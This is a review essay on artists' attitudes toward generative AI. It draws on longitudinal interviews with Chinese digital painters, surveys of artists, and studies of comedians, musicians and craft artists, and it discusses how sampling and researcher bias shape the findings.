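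The best evidence that the objection to skipping the making doesn't depend on training data comes from the designers in Turkey, some of whom missed doing the work themselves but didn't worry much about copyright. Credit wouldn't give them back that work. Secure pay would help people who use AI mainly to keep up, such as the romance novelists in Guo and colleagues' study who needed to put out more books, but it wouldn't answer the objection of those who think AI makes empty work even when its users take their time. A right to refuse AI protects an artist's own process, but some artists also care how everyone else makes things, such as the embroiderer who felt that she had betrayed other artists by asking ChatGPT a question.

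Consent, credit, pay and the right to refuse AI would not help an illustrator whom strangers accuse of using it. People can pass off a model's pictures as handmade even if it was trained with permission, and a list of the artists in its training data doesn't tell viewers which pictures it made. A comfortable income doesn't prove who drew something, and an artist who is free to refuse AI may still have to record the drawing of each picture as proof. Creative workers in both the interviews and the survey wanted people to be able to tell AI work from human work. One graphic designer pays for an image library that has filled up with AI pictures presented as something else, and she wants the platform to police it. Labels would help her, but sellers who disguise AI pictures have good reason not to label them.

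## How one group's attitudes changed over five years

Meng and colleagues asked the same Chinese digital painters the same questions every year from 2021 to 2025. This lets them test whether hostility to generative AI fades as artists get used to it. Most interview studies can't, because the researchers spoke to each artist only once. People often say that hostility to new tools fades with familiarity, and the history of photography and digital art gives them some support. If generative AI follows the same course, some of the objections that consent and pay wouldn't resolve may weaken on their own.

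### The painters and the interviews

The researchers recruited 17 painters in 2021 through WeChat, Weibo, Bilibili and other Chinese social media. Volunteers needed at least a year's experience of digital painting, some idea of what generative AI was, and a willingness to talk about it every year for five years. The 17 painters were between 19 and 34. Eleven were professionals at game studios, publishers or design firms, and six were hobbyists. Two researchers conducted every interview.

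The researchers have records from 17 painters for 2021, 15 for each of the next two years, and 14 for each of 2024 and 2025. Thirteen took part every year. Of the other four, a hobbyist left after the first interview, a concept designer left after 2023, an animator took part only in 2021 and 2023, and another animator missed one year.

These losses are small for a five-year study, but they may have skewed the later interviews. The concept designer said in 2022 that he didn't trust AI and was trying it because he feared being left behind. If he dropped out because he was sick of the subject, the later interviews make the group look a little friendlier to AI than it was.

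### From curiosity to resistance

In 2021, many of the painters were curious. An animator at a large company tried a couple of apps for an afternoon, typed in "warrior" and got figures with the wrong proportions. She thought the program was guessing.

A year later, image generators were widespread and her complaint had changed. She said that when she draws a forest, she draws from a place she has been, with its light and air, whereas AI works out what a forest "statistically looks like". She called that retrieval, not creation, and said quality wasn't the real problem.

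Other painters were blunter and called AI pictures "garbage" and "worthless collages". One hobbyist felt that calling AI pictures creative insulted years of training. An illustrator said that if AI could borrow from her drawings without asking, it was stealing her future opportunities. Another hobbyist asked what her signature meant now, since her name used to guarantee that a picture was original.

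Meng and colleagues call this phase protective resistance. The painters were defending abilities, such as observation, and claims, such as a signature, that they thought belonged to people. They knew more about AI in 2022 than in 2021 and liked it less, which is the first evidence against the idea that people come to accept AI as they become familiar with it.

### Handing over tasks

Between 2022 and 2024, several of the painters began to delegate some of their work to AI, as many writers do. They used it for references, colour schemes, backgrounds and rough sketches, but made the final choices and corrections themselves. The illustrator who had talked of stealing was generating backgrounds by 2024 and found it "extremely convenient". A game artist saved AI-generated comic characters on her phone because she liked their colours. A graphic designer had AI turn a general idea into a rough sketch,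 which he then discussed with the client.

Some did this without changing their attitudes. In 2022, one painter was still a hobbyist and felt cornered by colleagues who kept posting AI drafts in a group chat. By 2024 he worked for a large game company and said he had no choice, because AI could finish in a minute what took him ten days. He still believed his own work looked better, but said "that doesn't matter".

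Meng and colleagues found that the remaining hobbyists, who had no deadlines or clients, had more freedom to stay sceptical of AI, or to play with it and keep it out of their finished pictures.

### Where the painters ended up

By 2025 the painters' attitudes had diverged. The hobbyist who had worried about her signature had settled on a routine in which she sketches by hand, lets AI lay down the base colours, corrects whatever looks wrong, and does the final pass and all the details herself. She said it was "the only way I feel like the drawing is still mine". But she had always got stuck at colouring, so the routine also means she misses the practice she probably needed most.

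The game artist with the comic characters on her phone set a different limit. She allowed AI to do backgrounds, colour references and sometimes a rough layout, but not a character's face, because the face holds the expression and personality. If AI designed a face, she said, she would feel that she was approving someone else's work instead of drawing.

In 2022, one design student was among the angriest in the group and called AI pictures "visual gibberish". In 2025 he said, "I'm not even angry. I just don't know where I fit." He went through composition, colour, line, character design and storytelling, and was no longer sure what he could add to any of them. He had spent years on skills that a program could now match in fifteen seconds.

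The student's hostility faded, but only because he had come to think that the software was good. Some of the American writers who learned that they had preferred AI's work to a person's appealed instead to the value of writing itself. Nothing the student said suggests that he had a second objection of that kind.

The others' troubles were about money. In 2022 another game artist felt safe at his large company because he thought it depended on mood and narrative consistency, which AI couldn't manage. After leaving, he said in 2025 that he "finally understood the math". He explained that AI makes in three minutes what used to take him a month, and that when employers realize this, salaries are the first thing they cut. He had been earning around 7,000 yuan, and he knew people still in the industry who were being offered half that and were expected to use AI to make up the difference.

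His report of halved pay is second-hand, but the illustrator who generates backgrounds described something similar from her own work. One concept drawing a week used to count as fast at her company. With AI she can make three or four a day for about the same money, so at three a day in a five-day week, she earns about as much for 15 drawings as she used to for one. Clients also ask for more rounds of revision because she is "fast anyway".

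### What the counts for 2025 mean

Meng and colleagues give a few counts for the last year of interviews.

| What painters reported in 2025 | Number out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Tiredness with polished, similar-looking AI pictures | 6 |
| Shrinking pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment | 5 |
| A community split between rejecting and embracing AI | 4 |
| A decision to keep AI to the early, ideas stage | 2 |

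The numbers add up to 17, so some painters appear in more than one row. One painter more or less in a row would change its share by seven percentage points.

The counts also depend on what the painters happened to mention. The prepared questions cover copyright, pricing and anxiety, but not whether AI pictures have become boring or whether friends have fallen out over AI. A painter who was bored but didn't mention it isn't in the first row, so six is best read as a minimum. We also can't say that boredom was new in 2025, because the researchers give no such count for earlier years and one painter complained in 2022 that all AI art looked the same.

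The row about work is easier to check, because *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, the earlier paper on these painters, lists each one's job year by year. Nine of the 11 original professionals were still in the study in 2025, and seven of them had professional work. One painter who had been an animator at a large company had no professional work in 2023 and was an illustrator for a small company a year later. The list doesn't give reasons for the job changes, which could have many causes.

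The former animator was also one of the painters who were tired of AI. In 2022 she said that AI pictures had no warmth and erased the artist's struggle. By 2025 she was seeing them on every platform and thought they were all starting to look the same. She had muted three or four group chats where people showed off their latest AI pictures in the morning and somebody ranted in the afternoon that AI was destroying the industry. She was tired of both sides and "just wanted to draw my own things".

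This kind of fatigue can easily be mistaken for acceptance. Someone who has muted the chat no longer argues in it, so a researcher who counted angry messages would conclude that hostility was falling, even though that person's opinion of the pictures had hardly changed.

### Two papers about the same painters

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (November 2025) and *Where Does the Human End?* (September 2026) report the same study of 17 people with different emphases. Where they agree, the second therefore does not confirm the first.

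The earlier paper describes a fairly tidy progression from resistance to rapid acceptance to stabilisation. This account is based partly on a questionnaire that the painters filled in before each interview, apparently scored from 0 to 10. The table shows the group's average scores on two items. "Publishing ethics" is the researchers' name for attention to matters such as copyright and authorship.

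| Year | Painters | Overall attitude to AI | Publishing ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 2.18 | 7.82 |
| 2022 | 15 | 1.20 | 8.40 |
| 2023 | 15 | 5.07 | 9.07 |
| 2024 | 14 | 8.07 | 9.57 |
| 2025 | 14 | 7.57 | 9.57 |

The later paper leaves out the ratings. It stresses that the patterns were "recurring but non-uniform", and that some painters kept refusing generative AI, some redesigned their way of working, and others could no longer say what their role was.

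The uneven version is more believable, and the ratings partly support it. Between 2024 and 2025 the average attitude barely moved, but the painters' scores spread further apart, with the standard deviation rising from 1.21 to 1.83. In a group of 14, one or two people changing their minds could produce that increase. An average of 7.57 is also hard to reconcile with interviews in which painters often described lost pay and fatigue. Perhaps some painters were rating how capable AI had become rather than how they felt about its effects on them.

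The ratings are a rough guide for other reasons too. The significance tests assume 17 complete pairs of scores from one year to the next, but only 15 painters took part in 2022. The earlier paper also concludes that professionals became keener on AI than hobbyists, with averages of about 8 and 6 in 2025, but that comparison uses five professionals and four hobbyists. The five had professional work in every year, so the group excludes the two painters who had lost their professional status by 2025 and the animator who had lost hers for a time. Excluding the people with the most reason to complain probably made the professionals look more content.

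The quotations also differ between the two papers. The design student's despair is one short sentence in the earlier paper and a long, detailed passage in the later one. The animator's objection from 2022 is about pencils and markers in the earlier paper and about light in a forest in the later one. Translation, cutting or the choice of different passages from the same interview could explain these differences. The gist is usually the same, but the quotations aren't a reliable record of the painters' exact words.

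### What changed and what did not

Opinions of quality changed the most. On the questionnaire, the average score for the artistic value of AI pictures rose from 0.33 in 2022 to 6.43 in 2024, while the average score for worry that AI harms creativity fell from 7.40 to 2.57. In the interviews, painters used words such as "ugly" and "trash" 155 times in 2022 (about ten times per painter), 34 times in 2023, and almost never in 2024. Meng and colleagues now treat these word counts only as background, because the length of the transcripts and the painters' vocabulary also changed.

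In 2021 only one of the 17 reported using AI at all. By 2024 some were using it at work every week, whether or not they liked it.

The painters' concern about copyright and authorship was high at the start and rose while they were using AI more. The interviews may partly explain why this concern seemed so persistent, because every year the researchers asked whether training on data without authorisation was unethical, whether artists should be able to decide if their work is used, who should own the copyright in AI pictures, and which copyright problems were most urgent. Anyone answering these questions would seem to care about copyright. But the concern scores, which come from a separate questionnaire, also rose.

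The meaning of the concern also changed for the painters. In 2022 they mostly asked who had taken their pictures to train a model. Over the next two years, they asked who owned a client's picture made partly with AI, and how to credit it. By 2025 the question had become personal, and the hobbyist answered it with her four steps. Meng and colleagues note that Chinese courts ruled on AI and copyright in 2023 and 2024, which gave painters some of their vocabulary.

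A painter could think AI pictures were good, use them every week and still believe the company behind them had done something wrong. An interviewer who met these painters only in 2024 and asked only whether they used AI and found it useful would have reported that they no longer objected.

### Learning, peers and money

The painters' attitudes may have improved between 2022 and 2024 because they learned what AI was good for. They rated their understanding of it at 2.82 in 2021 and 7.57 in 2025. Novice artists at a Chinese college also tended to distrust AI until they had mastered it. But the painters' rating of their understanding had already risen to 4.00 in 2022, when their attitudes were at their lowest.

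The software was also improving. The pictures the painters admired in 2024 were not the ones they had called garbage in 2022, so we can't tell whether their attitudes changed because they got used to AI or because AI got better. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two. Showing the painters the same 2022 pictures every year would have helped. Growing fondness for those pictures would point to habit, and continued dislike would suggest that better software had changed their minds.

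Peer pressure explains why painters used AI that they didn't like. In 2022 they tried it because everyone around them was trying it. A concept designer said in 2023 that people in her group had laughed at AI drawings the year before and now posted them casually. In 2024 a client asked the game artist who reserves the face, almost in passing, whether her team used AI for concept sketches, as if that were standard, though the team was still debating it. By 2025 there was pressure both to use AI and to reject it. The hobbyist with the four steps felt caught between friends who insisted that real artists must reject AI and others who posted AI drafts every day.

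Peers can make an artist more or less favorable toward AI, depending on who they are. A tattoo artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues works in a shop where most people are vocally against AI. An artist who spent years among such colleagues would hear a lot about AI but would be unlikely to come to like it.

The third explanation is money, and for the professionals it is hard to separate from the other two. Within about two years, the painter who said he had no choice had become a professional, joined a large game company and begun working with colleagues who used AI.

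For *"Covertly Using" Generative AI in China's Gaming Industry*, Guo and Wen (2025) interviewed nine people in that industry between 2023 and 2025. By the follow-up interviews in early 2025, some who had not used AI at first had taken up several AI tools. Four of the nine had lost a job in the previous four years. One artist, who worked on a ten-person team that made art for other companies, disliked AI but used it, taking turns with his teammates on the only two computers fast enough to run it. His company had laid off more than half its staff as clients began generating their own pictures.

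These troubles had other causes besides AI. According to Guo and Wen, the Chinese game market shrank by about 10 per cent in 2022, its sharpest fall in eight years. Futurism, retelling interviews by the news site Rest of World, reported that a government freeze on game licences in 2021 had already put thousands of companies out of business. The painters would therefore have lost some of their pay even without AI. Other losses seem more directly tied to AI. In 2023 the games website 80 Level reported, from the same interviews, that companies now wanted a freelance illustrator only to fix small details, for a tenth of her old rate.

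Hobbyists couldn't be fired for refusing to use AI, but their attitudes also started near the bottom of the scale and had reached about 6 by 2025. This suggests that financial need doesn't explain the whole rise, though it may explain some of the gap between hobbyists and professionals. The comparison includes only four hobbyists, so this is little more than a hint.

### Where hostility has grown

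In the wider games industry, opinion has moved the other way. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a large trade event, runs a yearly survey of people who work in games. The share who thought generative AI was bad for the industry rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026, according to GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Among visual and technical artists, it was 64 per cent in 2026. *Dream machine* points out that more of them were using generative AI over the same years.

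People in games may judge AI by what it is likely to do to their own jobs. In GDC's 2026 survey, senior managers and business staff used AI far more than other workers did, and executives and business staff were the most likely to call its effect positive. This fits poorly with GDC's own interpretation, that the more people in games know about AI, the less they like it. More than a quarter of those surveyed had lost a job in the past two years, though few of them were told AI was the reason.

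GDC also surveys different people each year, and it changed the questionnaire so much in 2026 that it warns against most comparisons until 2027. These differences probably can't entirely explain a rise from 18 to 52 per cent. Some of the rise probably reflects a shift away from mixed views, since the share who called AI's impact mixed fell from 51 to 30 per cent in the last year. Survey respondents counted as AI users can include artists who object to it, such as one in Ukraine who told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

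Artists can also respond to more AI by moving away from it. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines uploads to Pixiv, a site where illustrators post their work, much of it fan art. Illustrators who drew characters from franchises such as Pokémon cut their uploads more if their franchise had seen a large influx of AI pictures. Those facing the most AI competition also began to avoid tags common on AI pictures and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. Upload data can't show what the illustrators thought, since someone who posts less may be discouraged, may have lost their audience, or may be drawing as much as ever without posting it.

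## How far the findings hold across art forms and for artists in general

The Chinese painters in Meng and colleagues' study all worked digitally, and a potter or a comedian may have different worries about AI. How well the interviews represent other artists depends on whom researchers interviewed and how they found them. Two studies included people unlike most of the artists described so far. Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, held workshops with comedians who used AI. Safir, Tahsin and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Agency in Art-making*, talked with rickshaw painters, henna artists, designers and others in Bangladesh. The table lists both alongside six of the main interview studies.

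| Study | Artists | People | Interviews held | Published | How researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Queer artists, United States | 15 | March–May 2024 | 2026 | Open web form on Reddit and Twitter |
| Meng and colleagues | Digital painters, China | 17 | Yearly, 2021–2025 | 2026 | Calls on Chinese social media |
| *Confrontation or Acceptance* | Art students, China | 20 | May–June 2024 | 2024 | One university's art college |
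| Guo and colleagues | Creative writers | 18 | November 2023–July 2024 | 2025 | AI forums, university mailing lists, referrals |
| Öztaş and Arda | Designers and others trained in Turkey | 14 | September–November 2023 | 2025 | Selected because they used AI at work |
| Sanchez and colleagues | Artists using machine learning | 30 | Mostly late 2024 | 2026 | Six online galleries |
| Mirowski and colleagues | Comedians, in Edinburgh and online | 20 | From August 2023 | 2024 | Festival performers and the researchers' contacts |
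| Safir and colleagues | Craft artists, designers and students, Bangladesh | 45 | March–December 2024 | 2025 | The researchers' contacts, then referrals |

### How recruitment tilts a sample

None of these researchers chose artists at random, because no complete list of artists exists. Guo and colleagues accepted only people who used AI, as did Öztaş and Arda. The seven visual artists who tried personal versions of Stable Diffusion had volunteered out of curiosity, but Taylor and colleagues' open call drew mostly critics of AI.

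A sample can change a great deal if one group is more willing to answer than another. Suppose 1,000 artists see a call for interviews, and 30 per cent of them oppose AI. The table shows who replies if 10 per cent of the more willing group and 2 per cent of the other group respond.

| Artists who see the call | Replies if opponents are keener | Replies if the others are keener |
|---|---|---|
| 300 opponents | 30 | 6 |
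| 700 others | 14 | 70 |
| Opponents' share of replies | 68% | 8% |

The same 1,000 artists could therefore look mostly hostile or hardly hostile. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because 10,000 artists responding at the same rates would still give 68 per cent or 8 per cent. Nobody knows the real response rates for any study in the list, so readers can't correct the counts.

The way a study recruits artists distorts its counts of how many hold each view more than it distorts the reasons they give, but it also leaves some reasons out. A study of current AI users misses people who tried AI for a year and gave it up, and they might have the most useful things to say about delegating work to it.

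The interviews also took place well before the papers came out. Taylor and colleagues' interviews were about two years old at publication, and Frątczak and colleagues' 2026 paper reports what UK artists said in 2022 and 2023. Remarks about what AI does badly go out of date fastest. The comedians in Edinburgh, for example, were judging jokes by GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind today's.

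### What surveys add

Surveys reach more people than interviews do. The best known, *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024), collected complete answers from 459 artists in 2023. About half of the people who took the survey came through social media, flyers at the University of Vermont, artists' email groups and personal contacts. The survey company Qualtrics supplied the rest from a panel. Anyone over 18 who identified as an artist or worked in an arts-related field could take part.

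| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Companies should have to disclose in detail what art they train on | 80% |
| AI models are a threat to art workers | 62% |
| AI models are a positive development for art | 45% |
| Both a threat and a positive development | 22% |
| If AI imitates an artist's style, the artist should own the result | 41% |
| The person who used the AI should own it | 39% |
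| The makers of the model should own it | 27% |

The three ownership figures add up to more than 100 per cent because each comes from a separate question, so some artists must have agreed with more than one.

Lovato and colleagues also asked what payment would be fair for training on an artist's work. They report that half of the respondents didn't need payment but cared about who profited. That half includes about 29 per cent who said they didn't need to profit but didn't want companies, or anyone else, to profit either. It also includes 18 per cent who would donate their work and 5 per cent who said only that they didn't need to profit. These last two groups, nearly a quarter of the answers, raised no objection to others making money.

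These artists were far friendlier to AI than the professional visual artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 99 per cent of whom disliked it. The two surveys were more than two years apart and asked different questions. They also reached different people, since Jiang and colleagues checked that their respondents were professionals. Recruitment may have inflated the 99 per cent, but that can hardly explain the whole figure. If only 30 per cent of those professionals disliked AI, those who did would need to have been about 230 times as likely to respond as the rest. If 90 per cent disliked it, they would need to have been about 11 times as likely. So dislike was probably very common in that group, even if 99 per cent is too high.

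A third survey, from the same year as Lovato and colleagues', shows how much the way respondents are recruited matters. *Glaze* (2023) presents software meant to protect artists from AI that copies their style. A few professional artists passed its survey on to their own groups. Ninety-one per cent of the respondents had read extensively about AI art and either knew or worried that models were training on their work. Seventy-eight per cent expected AI mimicry to affect their job security, and 94 per cent expected it to affect that of newer artists. People who belong to professional artists' groups and answer a survey about style mimicry have more reason than most to worry about it, and the researchers were developing a tool to address that worry.

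### Artists who don't fit either camp

Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, reanalysed Lovato and colleagues' data for the 252 practising artists in the United States. Sixty of them saw AI purely as a threat, 44 saw it purely as a good thing, and 55 agreed it was both. The other 93 fitted none of these groups, for instance because they were neutral.

The researchers found 137 different combinations of views on threat, usefulness, disclosure, ownership and payment among the artists. The most common was shared by only 18 people, who thought AI was both a threat and useful, wanted disclosure, thought artists should own AI work in their style, and would still donate their own art for training. The count of 137 somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the ownership questions alone produced 24 different sets of answers and the payment question 37. Even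 so, only about two-fifths of these artists fit the labels "for" or "against".

Artists who had used AI image models were nearly three times as likely as those who hadn't to call AI both a threat and a positive development (29.7 per cent against 10.9 per cent). In the full survey, users were also less likely to see it as a threat. Because the survey was taken only once, it can't show whether trying AI reassured some people or whether people who weren't worried were readier to try it.

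Going by the published percentages, about 59 per cent of the 252 artists surveyed had used AI to make art, whereas most of Taylor and colleagues' participants never used it and most of Jiang and colleagues' professionals did not use it in their work. The 252 included 108 painters and 49 photographers but only six illustrators, whose commissions image generators can most easily replace. A survey of artists can therefore include very few of the people who have been most vocal about AI.

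### Why artists accept AI in somebody else's field

Some artists draw original characters, inventing their histories and personalities as well as their looks, and often return to them for years. The *ORIBA* study recruited 14 such artists through advertisements on Weibo, Twitter and Instagram. ORIBA is a chatbot built on GPT-4 that plays the artist's character in conversation but does none of the drawing.

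Before they tried it, the artists rated systems that write dialogue, such as ChatGPT, 4.07 out of 5 on average, and image generators 3.07. Every score for the dialogue systems was 3 or higher, while scores for image generators ranged from 1 to 5. The artists were about equally familiar with both kinds, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the gap.

One artist objected that image generators mix in many unauthorised pictures and often reproduce the styles of the artists who made them. Another would not change her mind about AI images until it was settled who their authors were. One had been falsely accused of using AI. Companies have also trained text systems on writers' work without permission, so if consent were all that mattered, these artists should have disliked ChatGPT about as much as Midjourney. But some said that text generation didn't affect their passion for creating.

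A hypothetical novelist who would never let AI write a sentence might generate a picture of her villain for the book's cover. An illustrator who would never generate a picture might have a chatbot write the text for her website. Each gives AI a task that supports her own work but is the core of someone else's. The novelist loses no process she values, because she never painted covers, and the illustrator gets her text without having to enjoy writing it or learn to do it well.

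Artists are also poor judges of AI work outside their own art form. Professional writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment mostly rejected prompted AI prose, while lay readers slightly preferred it, and an illustrator is usually a lay reader. Artists also have a financial reason to accept AI more readily in other art forms than in their own. A novelist competes with AI novels, but she saves a fee by using AI for her cover, and an illustrator loses that fee.

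This makes the objection about process weak outside an artist's own field, but the objections about consent and lost work should still apply there. Some artists do apply them, such as the embroiderer who felt guilty about using ChatGPT. The *ORIBA* ratings suggest that many don't, though all 14 artists had signed up to talk to a chatbot, which would have put off people who dislike AI text. The study also doesn't test the reverse case, which would require asking novelists to rate the same two kinds of software.

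### Comedians and musicians

Comedians object to chatbots' content restrictions, a complaint painters seldom share. In Mirowski and colleagues' workshops, 20 professional comedians spent about 45 minutes each writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined an hour's group discussion. The systems refused some requests for material about particular groups, and the comedians called this censorship. Chatbot makers train their systems to avoid offensive language, but comedians often use it to mock the powerful or to reclaim insults aimed at people like themselves. A joke also depends on who tells it and to whom, and a chatbot has little information about either.

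The comedians mostly enjoyed the exercise, but most took no pride in what they wrote. One compared the writing to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The group gave the software an average score of 54.6 on an index of how well it supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent. Full-time stand-ups gave lower scores than improvisers, actors and directors, but with only 20 people this is weak evidence of a difference.

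All four researchers worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company made Bard, and they chose comedians who already used AI. They acknowledge that this choice probably made the scores more favourable than comedians in general would give. Because the sponsor's interest and the recruitment both made high scores more likely, the mediocre scores are fairly convincing evidence about the chatbots of 2023. The themes are less independent of the researchers' expectations. Before the workshops, the researchers expected complaints about stereotypes, censorship, missing context and blandness, and they asked about these subjects in the discussions.

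Musicians have long shared composition with software and other procedures. In *Usage des Intelligences artificielles dans la création musicale*, Zeller and Chevry Pebayle (2025) compare AI with games, published from the eighteenth century on, that let players compose pieces by chance. They analysed more than 4,000 comments from 2022 to 2024 on KVR and Gearspace, international forums where musicians and sound engineers discuss equipment and software. They used lexicometry, the statistical study of the words in a collection of texts, to look for what helps musicians make AI's output their own and what hinders them.

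People on a forum mostly write to one another rather than to an interviewer, so they may be franker. But Zeller and Chevry Pebayle also posted an online poll to provoke reactions, so part of the discussion was a response to them. The 4,000 comments may come from far fewer musicians, because a few enthusiasts can write hundreds. The sample would also miss musicians who never discuss software, such as some choir singers.

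Sturm, an engineer who also makes music, fed junk mail to Suno and Udio, systems that turn a written request into a complete recording, and released the results as an album in late 2024. In *I made this (sort of)*, Sturm (2025) describes the difficulty of having little to add to finished recordings beyond choosing, remixing or performing them again. Sturm thought that someone who only writes the prompt is no more the author than a restaurant customer is the chef.

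For a second album, Sturm played the violin without practising, because Udio seemed unable to produce anything that sounded unrehearsed. Artists who liked the glitches of early image models might sympathise. But Sturm doesn't depend on recognition as a musician and claims not to fear being replaced. A session player who records advertising jingles would probably be more worried.

### Photography and physical crafts

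A single art form can contain opposite views. In the survey reported in *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (Lovato, Zimmerman and Karson, 2025), photographers and designers appear more favourable to AI. But the six documentary photographers interviewed for *Generative AI in Documentary Photography* (Martinez, Caramiaux and Fdili Alaoui) doubted that AI could represent people's lived experience accurately, and they worried about trust. Viewers expect a documentary photograph to show something that happened. They don't expect this of a product photograph of a perfume bottle, so its photographer may be glad to have AI replace the background.

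The same article reports that artists in more physical forms, such as sculpture and crafts, were much less likely to see AI as a positive development. This finding rests on very few people, since the 252 American artists included only seven craftspeople and four sculptors.

Artists can dislike AI without feeling threatened by it. A stained-glass artist whom Johnston and Thue interviewed was untroubled because nobody could take the finished work and turn it into something else, as they could with writing or a computer file. The Bangladeshi craft artists similarly felt that AI could copy only part of what they do, but some were much more anxious.

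Rickshaw painters decorate the bodies and roofs of the three-wheeled vehicles with three or four layers of oil paint, each with a different drying time. Selim (a pseudonym), a 57-year-old painter, thought AI might reproduce the look of the pictures. But painters often have to change a design to suit the materials they have that day, and he thought AI couldn't reproduce the resulting texture. Some henna artists make their own cones from thin plastic and tape, because the pressure on the cone determines the thickness of the line.

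In these crafts the process often includes other people. Artists who paint Alpanas, decorative designs on floors, walls and streets, described neighbours joining in while volunteers redirected traffic. A henna artist said that a bride sits still for hours during the painting and waits another six or seven for the henna to dry, which shows her patience at the start of a new life. The artist accepted that AI could replicate the designs but said henna "is never only about the designs". The queer artists in Taylor and colleagues' study, who crocheted or made pottery for their friends, might well agree.

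The rickshaw painters' craft didn't make them feel safe. Selim, who thought it takes at least 20 years to become a good artist, asked, "Are they telling us to leave our line of work?" A younger painter, Jamal, said that "stealing has become a business" and that anyone who wanted original work should commission it. AI can't paint a rickshaw, but it can produce a cheap design in the same style, and the customer may not care about the layers.

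Safir and colleagues conclude that these artists put shared ownership ahead of individual worries such as plagiarism. That fits the Alpanas and the henna artists who don't charge relatives, but it fits Jamal less well, because he complained of theft in much the same terms as American illustrators.

### Countries and groups that researchers seldom reach

Artists in poorer countries also report problems that American or British interviewees rarely raise. In a 2024 paper, Mim, Nandi and Khan used interviews, focus groups and social media to study how image generators were affecting creative fields in Bangladesh. The generators handled the nuances of language poorly, failed to produce local art and architecture, and misrepresented the diversity of the country's people. Architecture students in Safir and colleagues' workshops said the leaves on generated trees looked foreign and the houses didn't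 feel like home.

TIME's profile *Linda Dounia Rebeiz* reports that the Senegalese artist asked DALL-E for buildings in Dakar and got squat, dirty low-rises that looked nothing like the city she knows. She mostly works with generative adversarial networks instead.

Many Western illustrators complain that AI imitates their work too well, while these artists complain that it covers too little of theirs. Collecting more Bangladeshi pictures would improve the coverage, but if companies collected them without asking, Bangladeshi artists would face the same problem as the Western illustrators, and Jamal has already objected to that. Newer generators may also draw Dakar better than the one Rebeiz tried.

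The evidence from Bangladesh is less independent than it seems, because Mim and Nandi also worked on Safir and colleagues' study. Many participants in that study had little experience of AI. The researchers showed the rickshaw painters cards explaining how it works and asked the workshop groups to discuss short stories, including one in which a young artist discovers that a website has trained AI on her pictures without her consent. Remarks made soon after hearing that story are better evidence of how people react to it than of how AI has affected them.

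Some groups are also underrepresented in studies from richer countries. Johnston and Thue contacted Indigenous and Black artists' groups in Canada, and several organisers shared their survey, but this brought few extra replies. Seventy-nine per cent of their respondents were white, compared with 70 per cent of Canadians. In Lovato and colleagues' survey, artists of colour were more likely than white artists to call AI a positive development, so having too few of them in a sample could make artists look more hostile to AI than they are.

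Older artists are even rarer in the interviews. The Chinese painters were all under 35 when their study began, as were 13 of the 14 character artists and everyone in Taylor and colleagues' study who gave an age. In Lovato and colleagues' survey, artists under 30 made up less than a quarter of the sample and were more likely than others to see AI as a threat. The interviews therefore draw heavily on the generation most worried about AI. Johnston and Thue did interview older artists, many of whom saw technology as optional.

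### The people asking the questions

Researchers' employers and beliefs can affect what they look for. A company, for example, has more reason to ask how artists would improve a chatbot than whether they want one. Google staff ran the workshops with comedians and the interviews with disabled artists. A Microsoft grant paid Sanchez and colleagues' interviewees, and one of Safir and colleagues' eight researchers works at Microsoft Research. The *ORIBA* researchers were evaluating a chatbot they had built. These ties don't make the results wrong, and Mirowski and colleagues published unflattering ones.

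Other commitments incline researchers against AI. Safir and colleagues set out to criticise the assumption that art belongs to individuals competing in a market, and they found artists who valued community. A researcher who started out interested in small businesses might have written more about Selim's income.

Few of these researchers state their own views as plainly as Johnston and Thue. One was optimistic about AI's potential but sympathetic to artists, and the other had strong concerns about the reliability of image generators. They discussed the themes together to bring out each other's assumptions. Disclosing their views lets readers look for bias, though it can't remove it.

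Individual questions can also bias answers. The interview guide for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* includes the question "How might AI disrupt the usual creative process?" A person who expects no disruption has to reject the question's premise. The guide for the Chinese painters is more balanced in one place, where it includes a question about whether they feel excited about AI, followed by one about whether they feel anxious.

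ChatGPT interviewed Sturm, with instructions to ask one question at a time about the albums. It called one answer "rich and candid" and later described musicians' admiration for polish as a cult, a word Sturm objected to. An AI interviewer could question thousands of artists cheaply, but one that praises every answer gives them little reason to reconsider. Many of the artists researchers most need to hear from would also refuse to talk to an AI.

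### What artists say and what they do

*Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (2024) points out that most studies of artists and AI rely on conversation, and only a handful involve artists experimenting with the software. Watching artists work can lead to different findings. A comedian asked only for an opinion might have dismissed AI comedy, but the workshops showed that people could enjoy writing comedy with AI and still not be proud of the result.

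Artists also have reasons to misreport how much they use AI. An illustrator who sells at conventions that ban it would risk their career by admitting to a generated background. An employee whose boss wants everyone to "embrace" it might exaggerate their use. One of the Chinese students admitted to handing in generated pictures and hoping nobody would notice, and was probably not the only one. Hidden use would make refusal look more common than it is.

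Survey researchers can use a list experiment to ask about things people may be embarrassed to admit. They would give half of a group of artists four harmless statements, such as "I have worked past midnight this month", and ask only how many are true. The other half would get the same four plus "I have sold work made partly with AI without saying so". If the first group averaged 1.5 and the second 1.7, about 20 per cent of the artists would have sold such work, and none of them would have had to admit it. The method needs many hundreds of people to give a reliable answer, far more than any of these interview studies had.
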